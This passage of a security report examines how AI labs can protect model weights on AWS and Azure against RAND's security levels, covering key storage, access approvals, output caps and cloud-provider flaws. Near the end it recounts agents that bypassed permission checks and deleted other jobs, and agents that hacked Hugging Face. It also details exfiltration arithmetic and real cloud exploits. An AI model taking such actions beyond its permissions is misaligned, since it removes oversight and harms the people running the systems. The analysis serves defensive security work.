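S3 Bucket Keys, a cost-saving option, removes much of this evidence. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes a temporary key that S3 keeps for a whole bucket, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. S3 fetches this key at least once for each requester. Until it expires, further reads produce no KMS request, so KMS neither logs them nor checks them against the key policy. The remaining log entries name only the bucket, and a condition tied to one file's address, like the one above, stops working. A checkpoint consists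 of relatively few large files, so a lab saves little with this option and should leave it off for weights.

### Which thefts this stops

Suppose a thief steals a role that has permission to read everything in the weight-storage account and tries to copy the bucket to one of his own. S3 has to decrypt each file to copy it, and KMS rejects the requests because the key policy does not name that role. In an exercise on the AWS security blog, the user removes a role from the key policy, and programs that act through the role can no longer read the bucket. A lab that detects an intruder can cut off new reads the same way, although the change may take a short time to take effect.

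A storage administrator acting alone also can't decrypt the weights. He can rewrite the bucket's rules and give himself every storage permission, but AWS's *Change a key policy* explains that nobody can use AWS's tools to change the policy of a key in a different account.

The storage administrator could still read the next checkpoint if the training job relies on the bucket's default encryption setting. He could switch that setting back to the keys that S3 manages, and S3 would then store the new weights in a form that he can read without the lab's key. The training job should name the master key in every upload, and a service control policy should deny any upload that doesn't. A rule on the bucket could also deny these uploads, but the storage administrator could delete it. AWS also recommends giving the key's full identifier instead of its short alias, because KMS looks up an alias in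 the uploader's account and may find a different key there.

Key separation does not stop an attacker who controls a program that is allowed to decrypt. KMS cannot distinguish a hijacked training job's request from a healthy job's. Even a job that only writes checkpoints can usually decrypt them, because large files are usually uploaded in parts, and AWS requires permission both to generate data keys and to decrypt for such uploads. A lab can limit the loss by giving each model its own master key, so that malware in the job that trains the next model cannot decrypt the finished ones.

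The key no longer protects the weights once they are loaded, since an attacker who can read the memory of the GPUs or other accelerators does not need to contact KMS. Withdrawing the key then stops new servers from loading the model but does not affect servers already running it.

### Four ways to hold the master key

A lab on AWS can leave the master key in the shared key service, move it to an HSM that serves no other customer, or keep it outside AWS. If it leaves the key in the shared service, it can restrict the release of data keys to machines that prove what code they run. Other clouds have similar options: Azure's Managed HSM gives a customer its own HSMs, and Google's Cloud External Key Manager keeps keys outside Google's cloud.

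| Arrangement | Who could still get the key or its use | What fails if the key store is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key service | Permitted roles and the key account's administrators; AWS staff only if AWS's own controls fail | New model loads and checkpoint saves |
| Single-customer HSM in the cloud | Permitted roles, the key account's administrators and the lab's HSM administrators | The same, and the lab has to restore its own HSMs |
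| Key store outside the provider | Permitted roles while the store is connected, and whoever runs the outside store | The same, also when the network link breaks; if the outside key is lost, so are the weights |
| Release to a proven machine | Approved code on a running machine, and anyone who can change the key policy | The same as the shared service; a server with an unapproved software image also cannot load the model |

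AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) runs on a fleet of hardware security modules (HSMs) that hold keys for many customers, which *Key stores* calls a "tenant-agnostic fleet." The HSMs meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. AWS says they have no virtualization layer that divides one device among customers. A master key is readable only inside an HSM, and only for the few milliseconds an operation takes. AWS says there is no mechanism for anyone, including its own operators, to view or export a readable key. Administrative work on the HSMs requires several AWS employees acting together. Outsiders audit the service, but customers still have to trust AWS's controls because AWS designs and runs both the HSM fleet and the software that checks the policies.

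AWS commits to 99.999 percent availability for these keys, or about five minutes of downtime a year. A lab can also generate the master key itself and import it. It can then delete the imported key immediately or set an expiry date, but to be able to restore it, the lab must keep its own copy, which a thief could steal. Imported keys use the same shared HSMs.

With AWS CloudHSM, the lab owns and manages a single-customer cluster of hardware security modules (HSMs) in AWS's data centers, and AWS Key Management Service (KMS) forwards requests to it. AWS offers no availability commitment for this arrangement and says customers must not use it for high-volume work with S3.

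A lab can keep the number of requests to the key store low by encrypting the whole model under one data key before uploading it, so that each server makes a single request. If 1,000 servers load a two-terabyte model stored as 400 files within ten minutes, they make fewer than two requests a second. If S3 does the decryption instead, the servers cause 400,000 requests, or about 670 a second.

AWS states that its custom key stores, which include CloudHSM, are "not more secure" than the shared service. That is fair if the shared fleet works as AWS describes. The case for a separate device is that it limits the damage from an unknown flaw in the fleet, and AWS does not address that possibility in its comparison.

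**A key store outside the provider.** Here KMS sends each request to a proxy, a program the lab runs, which forwards it to the lab's own key manager. According to AWS's *External key stores*, KMS first encrypts the data with its own key material and the lab's key manager then encrypts the result, so neither AWS nor the lab can decrypt it alone. The proxy can also apply the lab's own rules to each request and keep its own log. If an attacker gets AWS's permission system to approve a request it should deny, the proxy may still reject it, a second check that the other arrangements lack.

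Keeping the keys outside AWS makes the lab's systems less reliable. AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its region and the key manager, makes no availability commitment, and advises against the arrangement unless a customer has a fixed requirement to hold keys elsewhere. The external store is also an imperfect emergency switch. Disconnecting it makes all its keys unusable, but some AWS services briefly keep data keys in memory and can keep using them until the customer shuts down the resource or the stored copy expires. Nor does holding the key outside AWS ensure that the lab guards it well, since AWS accepts a software key manager running in any other cloud.

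AWS can restrict the release of a key to a machine that has proved what software it is running. It supports this for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments for sensitive processing, and, since September 2025, for whole virtual servers in both GovCloud and the ordinary regions (AWS, 2025). The lab builds a software image and records its measurement, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. When a server starts, a component called NitroTPM measures the server's software and produces a signed attestation document that contains the result and a public key. The server sends this document to KMS with its request for the data key.

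An example key policy from AWS allows the request only if it comes from a server with a specified role and the attestation document shows two specified boot measurements. KMS then encrypts the data key with the public key in the document, and AWS says only that server or enclave can decrypt it. A thief who steals the role's credentials and uses them from his own laptop cannot get the data key decrypted. S3 does not present such a document when it decrypts a file on a server's behalf, so the lab has to use client-side encryption.

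The measurement shows what software the server started with. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in that software acts from a machine that has already passed the test. Every software update changes the measurement, and someone has to add the new value to the key policy before the updated servers can load the model. The lab should give that job to the key team, so that an engineer who slips malicious code into an image cannot also approve it.

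### RAND's clauses on keys

At SL1, RAND asks only for 128-bit encryption, in storage and across untrusted networks. SL2 raises this to 256 bits for stored weights and requires a key management system and authentication to use the decryption keys. RAND wants protection that goes "beyond just programmatic access control", and gives the example of a key generated from a password or an authentication device. S3's default encryption uses a long enough key but has no separate authentication for it, so it does not meet SL2. A lab-owned master key in KMS comes much closer, because each request must carry a valid signature and pass a second set of permissions. A strict assessor could still object that KMS itself controls access through software permissions and that the key is not generated from a password. However, RAND names a cloud provider's key store as an example of a suitable key management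 system, which suggests that it did not mean to exclude such services.

At SL3, the device clause in RAND's benchmark applies to keys as well as weights, so the shared KMS fleet doesn't meet it. A single-customer HSM meets it for the master key, as does an outside key store if the lab runs it on a device that isn't also used for anything less secure.

The data key needs the same care, because if S3 decrypts the files, its shared machines briefly hold both the data key and the weights. At SL3, RAND also says that no third-party service may have access to the weights. It can't mean every cloud service, because it allows cloud storage at this level, but client-side encryption would remove the doubt about storage, since S3 would never hold the unencrypted weights. To keep the data key off shared machines entirely, a lab must also have its servers call the HSM directly instead of going through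 KMS.

A lab that serves several regions has to set up and protect a separate set of keys in each, because S3 requires the master key to be in the same region as the bucket and AWS's custom key stores do not support multi-region keys. The overall grade depends on the least protected set.

At SL4, RAND wants the weights encrypted with a key that exists only in the trusted execution environment that generated it. This environment is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It may run only audited code, which must output the model's responses and never the weights or the key. RAND qualified this measure with "when available" because the technology was still immature on GPUs in 2024.

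None of the four arrangements meets the SL4 clause. Release to a proven machine comes closest, but it sends the key from an HSM to the server, whereas RAND wants the key to be generated in the server's protected area and stay there. Meeting the clause would change how a lab distributes its models. A thousand servers can open the same encrypted file with an ordinary master key, but if each protected area generates a key that never leaves it, each needs its own encrypted copy of the weights, and the lab needs a secure way to pass the weights between protected areas.

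SL5 adds a ban on any recovery route. If the lab loses a key, RAND accepts that the data are "lost forever". AWS's *Durability protection* describes spare HSMs for the shared key service, kept offline in safes at several sites so that AWS can restore customers' keys after a disaster. Opening a safe takes a security officer and a KMS operator from two independent teams, and company policy requires several operators to be present when they use the contents. These precautions are sensible for a bank or a hospital, which would suffer more from losing its data than from a remote chance of theft, but the safes disqualify the service under SL5 because they provide a second way to get the keys.

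A lab could satisfy the rule with its own HSM if nobody, including a provider, backed up the key. To avoid losing the model if the HSM broke, the lab could keep a second copy of the weights encrypted with an unrelated key, but that copy would also have to meet every other SL5 requirement.

### Where better key storage stops raising the level

Key separation alone can satisfy only the key clauses of SL2 and SL3. It also helps meet SL3's requirement for two independent security layers, but only for the stored file. If the lab keeps the master key outside AWS, under different administrators and behind a proxy with its own rules, a thief who defeats the storage permissions still lacks the key. Obtaining the outside key would not be enough either, because the thief would also need the file and AWS's half of the encryption.

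The same design does not give the loaded model a second layer of protection. The inference role needs access to both the file and the key, so an attacker who takes over a running inference server gets access to both, wherever the key is stored. Once a lab has a dedicated key store, it gains more from reducing the number of people and programs that can act through such a role, and from limiting how much data they can send out, than from isolating the key further.

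## Restricting who and what can reach the weights

Encryption does not stop a person or program that has permission to use the key, so a lab also has to limit who gets that permission and what they can do with it. RAND bases its access rules on "sensitive interactions", which it defines as direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, or to any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. In the cloud, this covers much ordinary administration. An engineer who edits a key policy or the script that starts inference servers performs a sensitive interaction even if she never opens a weight file.

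### Security keys and permanent logs at SL2

At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights, as long as employees who don't need it are excluded. Team members must connect from the internal network or through an encrypted tunnel into it, and they must log in with a hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in and touches. The key responds only to the genuine login page, so a fake page gets nothing an attacker can use. RAND calls for a new login for every sensitive interaction, or at least for any that comes more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after the last one.

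Most cloud logins don't require a new security-key touch for each action. An engineer who signs in to AWS through her company's login service typically receives credentials that work for an hour or more, and malware on her laptop can use them for all of that time. AWS policies can refuse a request if the user's last second-factor check was too long ago, but only if AWS did the check itself. A lab that checks its staff at its own login service can put sensitive actions behind an internal tool that requires a touch each time, and give engineers no other way to perform those actions.

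SL2 also requires a log of every sensitive interaction, in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. On AWS, a lab can send its CloudTrail logs to a bucket in a separate account and turn on Object Lock for that bucket. In Object Lock's strict "compliance" mode, not even the account's root user can delete or overwrite a log file until its retention period ends. Closing the account would still destroy the logs, so the lab needs a policy that forbids closing it. By default, CloudTrail records administrative actions but not reads of individual files, so the lab has to turn on read logging for the weight bucket.

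### Temporary access and second approvals at SL3

SL3 addresses attackers who are employees or have taken over an employee's laptop, so its controls no longer rely on any one trusted person. Nobody may have persistent access; permissions expire and holders must renew them. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. Security staff must also review each sensitive action before it takes effect, and RAND accepts that this may cause a significant delay.

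For people who need to use the weights, a lab can build this with a cloud role that normally has no members:

1. An engineer asks to use the role and states the task and the time it will take.
2. A colleague confirms the need, and a member of the security team reviews the request.
3. The engineer touches her security key, and the access tool gives her the role for a few hours.
4. The permission lapses without anyone having to remember to remove it.

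Azure's Privileged Identity Management and Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager offer most of this as standard services. For AWS, Amazon publishes an open-source tool called TEAM, and other companies sell similar products.

Changes to code and policies need a separate mechanism. The lab can keep its cloud policies as text files in a code repository and let only an automated pipeline apply them, after the required approvals. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the approvals, for example with a "force submit" feature or by editing files directly. On a cloud, the people most likely to be able to bypass them are a repository administrator who can switch off the approval rule, an engineer who can change a policy by hand in the web console, and whoever holds the emergency login for outages. RAND's wording doesn't specify whether the person who wrote a change counts as one of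 the two required people. Requiring two other reviewers satisfies either reading.

RAND also limits how many people may have each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on a server that restricts the code's output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may have the ability to copy the weights. Each copy, for example to a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

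To check these numbers, a lab has to count everyone who could gain the ability to copy the weights, not only the members of one group. That includes administrators who can add themselves to the copying role, anyone who can rewrite the access tool, and administrators of the management account if they can enter the weight-storage account. In a large company, these people alone could fill the 20 places, leaving none for researchers.

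The more people have access, the more likely it is that one of them will sell it or give in to threats. Suppose that each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does is about 63 percent among 1,000 people, 10 percent among 100 and 2 percent among 20. If a theft requires two of the 20, the chance falls to about 0.02 percent. That last figure understates the risk from hacking, because an attacker who breaks into one laptop through a software flaw can often break into a second the same way. A small group is also cheaper to vet, and RAND calls for extensive screening every six months for each employee with access to the weights.

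### Three permitted interfaces

Anyone who can read a weight file can copy it, so at SL3 even authorized staff must not have ordinary read access. They have to work through an interface that makes copying hard. RAND describes three such interfaces and lets the lab's security team reject some or add others.

One option is a small set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. The public already uses models this way, sending in text and getting back words or the model's scores for possible next words. For researchers who fine-tune a model, RAND suggests two functions. The first runs numerical inputs through the model and returns the final layer's output. The second runs the calculation backward. It takes gradients at the final layer, which show how a change there would affect the model's error, and returns the gradients at the input. Researchers can train with these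 two functions without seeing the layers in between.

The reviewers have to look for indirect copying. If a function returns one chosen weight, a script can copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) they like. An engineer could write one that equals a chosen weight.

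A security incident at Anthropic shows the difference between using a model and having its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that document on the security blog ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an access key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Nobody reached the weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but doing so would not have disabled a stolen copy of the weights.

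The capped server is more flexible because researchers can run any code next to the weights, but it limits how much data can leave. In RAND's example, one connection accepts only code and data, and another returns only results, at no more than 400 KB an hour. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below a threshold such as 1 percent of the size of the weights.

On an isolated network, engineers may read the weights freely and produce as much output as they want. The computers have no outside connections, and guards or scanners keep phones and storage devices from entering or leaving the room. This works because a person can take little out of the room in memory or on paper. RAND considers this approach promising for the most flexible work but more expensive and harder to expand.

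A standard cloud account can't provide an isolated network in this sense. A customer can create a cloud network with no route to the internet, but the provider's control plane still manages it, and engineers have to connect to it from somewhere else. To isolate the network, the lab would need its own room and machines, or a custom facility. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity, though the prototypes lacked the matching physical security. It also planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

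Many existing research tools fit none of the three interfaces. RAND names popular software for debugging and interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behavior. These tools give the user full access to the weights. An interpretability researcher may load a model into an interactive session, read some weights, change others and record the values that each layer produces. A security team can't write and certify a function in advance for every such step.

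A researcher could do this work on the capped server but could export very little of the output. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 values per token, a single token yields a million values, or 2 MB at two bytes each. At 400 KB an hour, those values would take five hours to leave the server. The researcher would have to analyze them on the server and send back a summary. If each chart is 100 KB, she could export four an hour, which is enough for a planned experiment but slow if she needs each chart to decide what to look at next.

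### How much a capped server lets out

RAND gives two examples of an output cap, and they allow very different amounts. The server's limit of 400 KB an hour is about 110 bytes a second (RAND gives about 100 bits a second, apparently a slip for bytes). At that rate, a server could release 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model. A lab could run two such servers, but not three, and stay within the suggested 1 percent.

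The other example is a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the model. The two examples are incompatible on the same server, since 1 GB would take 104 days to transfer out at the first example's limit of 400 KB an hour.

Both results look worse once the lab allows for compression. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. A thief can store each weight in 4 bits, where 16 is common, and still have a model that performs decently. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous without the rest. These two savings alone would shrink a 16-bit model by a factor of 16. With the tenfold discount, the 1 TB model counts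 as 100 GB:

| Arrangement | Output per year | Share of 1 TB | Share of 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| One researcher at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| 50 accounts at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 600% |
| 100 accounts at 1 GB a month, the SL3 maximum number of people | 1,200 GB | 120% | 1,200% |

RAND defends the monthly quota by arguing that theft would take too long to be feasible or useful. That argument is reasonable for one disgruntled researcher, who would need more than eight years to take even the compressed model, but it fails for a criminal group that controls all 50 accounts. The group could finish in two months, and RAND assumes that criminal groups can work on a target for several months.

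To stay below 1 percent of the compressed size, a lab would have to limit its researchers' combined output to 1 GB a year, which is about 114 KB an hour in total, or 20 MB a year for each of 50 accounts. The 1 percent threshold is only an example, and RAND doubts that so small a share of the weights would be useful to a thief. A lab could therefore argue for a somewhat higher cap, but not one that lets out several compressed copies a year.

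Even the generous quota is far better than none, because an uncapped link of 10 gigabits per second moves 1 TB in about 13 minutes and the compressed model in 80 seconds. That is about 65,000 times the average rate the 50 quotas allow together.

A cap of this size can't apply to a public chatbot. A model that gives a million answers a day at 2 KB each sends out 730 GB a year in normal use. At SL3, the lab therefore has to protect the public service through monitoring and the design of its functions, whereas at SL4 a hardware limit covers every connection. For SL3, RAND asks for automatic alerts on sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read, and for a limit on how fast any one set of credentials can use the model.

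### Which cloud controls can count bytes

Most of the controls that a cloud customer has restrict where data may go, not how much of it:

| Control | What it restricts | Can it enforce a byte cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Service control and resource control policies | Which identities may make which requests, and to whose resources | No |
| Firewall rules and private connections to cloud services | Which addresses or services a server can reach | No, an allowed connection can carry any amount |
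| Bandwidth of a private line | Speed | Only a very loose one; a 50-megabit line, about the slowest AWS offers, moves 1 TB in under two days |
| Request quotas on an interface | Number of requests | Only if the lab also limits the size of each reply |
| A gateway that the lab runs | Bytes per user and in total | Yes, if it is the only way out |
| Traffic logs and alarms | Nothing | No, they report the volume afterward |

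A lab on a standard cloud can meet the SL3 cap, but it has to build the gateway itself. The gateway can be a small server that counts the bytes leaving the weight servers and closes the connection once a user or the whole group reaches the limit. It should be in a separate account with different administrators, so that a researcher who takes over a weight server cannot raise his quota.

Alarms are too slow to replace it. AWS's standard network traffic logs summarize connections over ten-minute intervals by default, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry 750 GB in that time.

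Data can leave a cloud account without passing through a gateway. If an engineer shares a snapshot of a server's disk with another account, the provider copies the data inside its own systems and nothing crosses the lab's network. A program can also write pieces of the weights into its log messages or the names of files it creates. The lab has to use a service control policy to forbid snapshot sharing, and send logs through the gateway so that they count toward the cap.

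Destination controls are still useful. A rule that blocks writes to outside storage denies a thief the fastest route, so he has to find a slower one that the lab can watch. But if he controls an approved destination, such as an authorized researcher's hacked laptop, the rule doesn't stop him from sending data there, and only the cap limits what he gets.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February, lists ten notable security controls in an appendix on model weights. They protect the models that Anthropic places under ASL-3, the stricter of its two sets of safeguards. Six of the ten have a fairly close counterpart in RAND's benchmarks:

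| Anthropic's control | Closest rule in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hardware security keys for logins | The same rule at SL2 |
| Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour | Repeated logins at SL2, where RAND's example is 60 seconds |
| A second employee approves requests for access to weights | Approval by more than one person at SL3 |
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments | The capped server at SL3 |
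| Cloud policies that keep weights out of storage beyond the security perimeter | A few central storage locations at SL3 |
| Only pre-approved software runs on employee devices | Approved software lists at SL4 |

The other four are approved devices, network separation, central monitoring, and a rule that rejects privileged requests from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid.

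The list gives no figure for the data limit or the number of people with access, so outsiders can't compare either with RAND's numbers. Anthropic also states a more modest purpose for the data limit, which is to make large-scale theft of weights "more time-consuming and detectable". A limit that increased the time needed to steal 1 TB from 13 minutes to a week would fit that description, while RAND's 1 percent cap would increase it to a century.

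Logins that expire after an hour give little protection without a limit on how much data can be transferred out. In an hour, a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry 4.5 TB, more than four copies of a 1 TB model.

Anthropic removed some details about second approvals from the public version of the February document. In August it published the same ten controls but withheld caveats on six without saying which six, according to ai.rud.is. Because of the redactions, an outside assessor can't assume that any one of the ten works without exceptions, though there are good reasons not to describe weak points to attackers.

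Earlier documents show where some of these controls came from. In non-binding plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would end persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Staff would get temporary access after a hardware key prompt, a justification and an employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. These tools are similar to RAND's idea of reviewed functions but are not on the February list. The company also planned to use fake weights that trigger an alarm when someone opens them. RAND includes such traps at SL3 but notes that many experts believe they are ineffective. The ASL-3 measures Anthropic described in May 2025 included two-party authorization and limits on outgoing bandwidth.

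The February document excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic defines them as insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. These are largely the people RAND's SL3 headcounts and interfaces are meant to restrain. A second approval and a data limit would hinder such an insider, but Anthropic does not claim they would stop one.

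### The dispute over headcounts and rate limits

RAND's SL3 limits fall between the views of experts who wanted access cut to the low tens of people and those who saw no need to. The limits allow only 20 people to copy weights, which fits the strict view, but allow 100 people to access a server with capped output. RAND reasons that better interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity, because a researcher who can't copy the weights adds much less risk than one who can.

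That reasoning depends on the caps working, and RAND describes a heated debate among the experts about that too. Supporters of rate limits considered them extremely useful and thought a lab could introduce them without much effect on legitimate work. Opponents said the limits don't work and severely harm legitimate use.

The supporters have a good case for work that needs only text or scores, such as testing how a finished model answers questions. The opponents have a strong case about interpretability and debugging, as the five-hour wait for one token's values suggests. They are also right that a cap fails if data can leave by even one route that bypasses it. A cap also protects small models less. A server limited to 400 KB an hour would release 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model in a year, but 17.5 percent of a 20 GB model. RAND acknowledges that rate limits may become unworkable if much smaller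 models become dangerous.

Anthropic has used bandwidth limits since 2025, which shows that a frontier lab can operate with some limit in place. But this isn't evidence that a lab could work under a limit as tight as RAND's unless the size of Anthropic's limits is known.

### AI agents with credentials

RAND counts the people who can access the weights, but AI agents now also use credentials inside labs. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it occasionally gives the model "relatively sensitive internal access", which increases the risk of exposing sensitive data.

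ai.rud.is recounts a case at Anthropic in which the usual checks on an agent were missing. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the failures behind the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as mostly incidental harm.

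Limiting access to 100 people offers little protection if each of them can start any number of agents with the same access. Suppose each person runs ten agents and the lab gives every agent its own quota of 1 GB a month. Together the agents could take out 12 TB a year, or 12 copies of a 1 TB model. The lab should make each person share one quota with all of their agents, including those started by other agents. It should also give agents a separate role with fewer permissions than the engineer has, and it should not count an agent's approval toward the two approvals that SL3 requires.

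Hardware keys help here because an agent can't physically touch one. But if a single touch opens an hour-long session, the agent can use the rest of the hour, which is another reason to ask for a touch at each sensitive action. A cap on the total output of the weight servers is harder to get around because it applies to all people and agents combined.

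## Provider flaws that cross account boundaries

The boundary around a weight-storage account is a set of checks in software that the provider writes and all its customers share. When a program requests a file, that software must identify the customer making the request before it applies the lab's policies. If it misidentifies an attacker as one of the lab's administrators, the attacker gets in even if the policies are flawless. A shared service may also hold a key to many customers' data, and an intruder who takes over the service can use that key to bypass the customers' own checks. Researchers have found both kinds of fault in Microsoft's cloud, and spies have exploited a fault in its login system.

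### Two flaws in one Azure database service

In August 2021 two researchers at the security company Wiz gained full access to the databases of several thousand customers of Cosmos DB, a major Azure service. Wiz's *ChaosDB* (2021) traces the problem to a notebook feature that Microsoft added in 2019 for charting stored data. Microsoft had configured the feature wrongly, so a customer could use one notebook to break into other customers' notebooks and collect their primary keys, which are long-lived secrets that let anyone who holds them read, change or delete a database. Microsoft turned the feature on by default in February 2021, so even customers who had never opened a notebook could have their keys stolen.

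Wiz estimated that the flaw had existed for at least several months, possibly years. Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours of the report, but any key stolen earlier would keep working until the customer replaced it. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) reports that the company searched its logs and found no intruder other than the researchers. Microsoft advised key replacement only to customers the research might have affected, over 30 percent of the total. Wiz urged every customer to replace their keys, in case someone else had found the flaw first. Customers could check for unfamiliar network addresses themselves only if they had turned on diagnostic logs.

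Wiz later found another way into the same service. Its *CosmosEscape* (2026) describes a flaw in how Cosmos DB ran queries in the Gremlin query language. The flaw let the researchers run their own code on a gateway that many customers shared. From there they could reach a signing key and use it to retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. The signing key also gave access to a directory of accounts, which an attacker could search for a particular organization. Databases that their owners had cut off from the public internet were exposed too, because the compromised gateway enforced that restriction.

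Wiz reported the flaw on November 20, 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point two days later. Microsoft finished replacing the underlying design in July 2026, and Wiz published its findings on July 30. Microsoft said its access logs showed no activity except the researchers' tests. It did not ask customers to take any action.

A lab would normally keep its weights in file storage, so neither flaw gave direct access to them. But Wiz points out that Microsoft's own services, including its login service Entra ID, also store data in Cosmos DB. Wiz raises the possibility of an attack on those services but does not describe carrying one out.

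Other providers have had similar problems. In November 2020 Wiz found three flaws in AWS services that let anyone read from or write to other customers' accounts. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that outside researchers had found a flaw in its container service that could expose data other customers had left on disks.

### A login flaw that reached every Entra tenant

The flaw most relevant to model weights was in Entra ID, where each customer organization has its own directory, or tenant. Mollema found it in July 2025 and describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025). Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when contacting one another. An old Entra interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in any other tenant, including Global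 Admins, who hold the most powerful role.

Global Admins can grant themselves rights over all of their organization's Azure subscriptions. An attacker could therefore have reached a lab's storage and servers from their own tenant, no matter how carefully the lab had separated its accounts. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

No customer setting would have blocked the attack, because Actor tokens bypass the rules that Entra customers set for logins. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs, but changing it usually created an entry under the name of a genuine Global Admin. A thief would have had to change permissions to reach the weights, so a lab that was alerted to every new grant of administrator rights might have noticed the attack.

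Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after Mollema reported it, and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. He doesn't say when the flaw first appeared. Practical 365's *Death by Token* notes that it went undetected throughout Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a security program announced in November 2023, about 20 months before Mollema's report.

### The stolen key behind the Storm-0558 attack

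In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts.

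When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it could forge tokens. These should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but a flaw in the checking software let them open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process caused a major outage.

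The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June. It paid for a premium license that recorded each access to a mailbox, and its security team had written an alert for unusual entries. The Commerce Department did not have that license, and when Microsoft turned on the extra logging, the earlier history was still missing. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, 40 days after the first access it identified. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had stolen the key.

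The Board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It found that other large providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Where possible, Google checks each login token against a record of the tokens it has issued. AWS derives narrow signing keys for each user or role, and a signed request authorizes only one action. Oracle gives every customer a separate key pair. The attack is therefore stronger evidence against Azure than against the other clouds. However, these controls address forged logins and would not necessarily stop a flaw like the ones in Cosmos DB.

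Storm-0558 took email, and Microsoft found no sign that the group had entered other services. According to the Board, the group could also have used the key to access other Microsoft cloud applications. Microsoft believes the group held back to reduce the risk of detection.

### Which designs would have limited the damage

The causes of the four cases suggest what a more isolated design would have achieved, although nobody tested most of these alternatives:

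| Case | Separate account | Separate organization | Key outside the provider | Government region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB, 2021 | No, for data in the affected database | No | Only if the customer encrypted the data before uploading it | Unknown |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | No | No | Only if users encrypted their messages themselves | Probably, if it rejected tokens signed with the ordinary cloud's keys |
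| Entra ID, 2025 | No | No | Yes for stored weights, if the lab encrypted them itself and the key store did not accept Entra logins | Probably, against an attacker in the ordinary cloud |
| CosmosEscape, 2026 | No | No | Only if the customer encrypted the data before uploading it | Unknown |

A second organization would not have helped because the provider's software treated the attacker as a legitimate user of whichever organization he chose. Separate accounts still limited the damage from the Cosmos DB flaws in one way, since a stolen database key opened that database but not the file storage in other accounts.

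An external key offers less protection if the provider decrypts files on request. A request made with a forged administrator identity looks genuine, so the lab's key manager will approve it unless its own rules block it. If the lab's servers encrypt the weights before upload, the thief gets only ciphertext and needs a separate login to the key store. If that login depends on the provider, the same forged identity will give access to both the files and the key store. Even with an independent login, someone with a Global Admin's rights could tamper with the inference servers, where the weights are readable.

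Government regions probably gave more protection in the Entra case. Mollema thinks an attack from the public cloud into one of Microsoft's national clouds was unlikely to work, because the national clouds sign tokens with their own keys. He thinks the flaw probably worked between customers of the same national cloud, but he had no access to one and could not test this. A product sold to government agencies does not necessarily have this protection. The State Department had a premium license of that kind from Microsoft, and its mail system still accepted the forged tokens. A lab should therefore ask which signing keys a region accepts.

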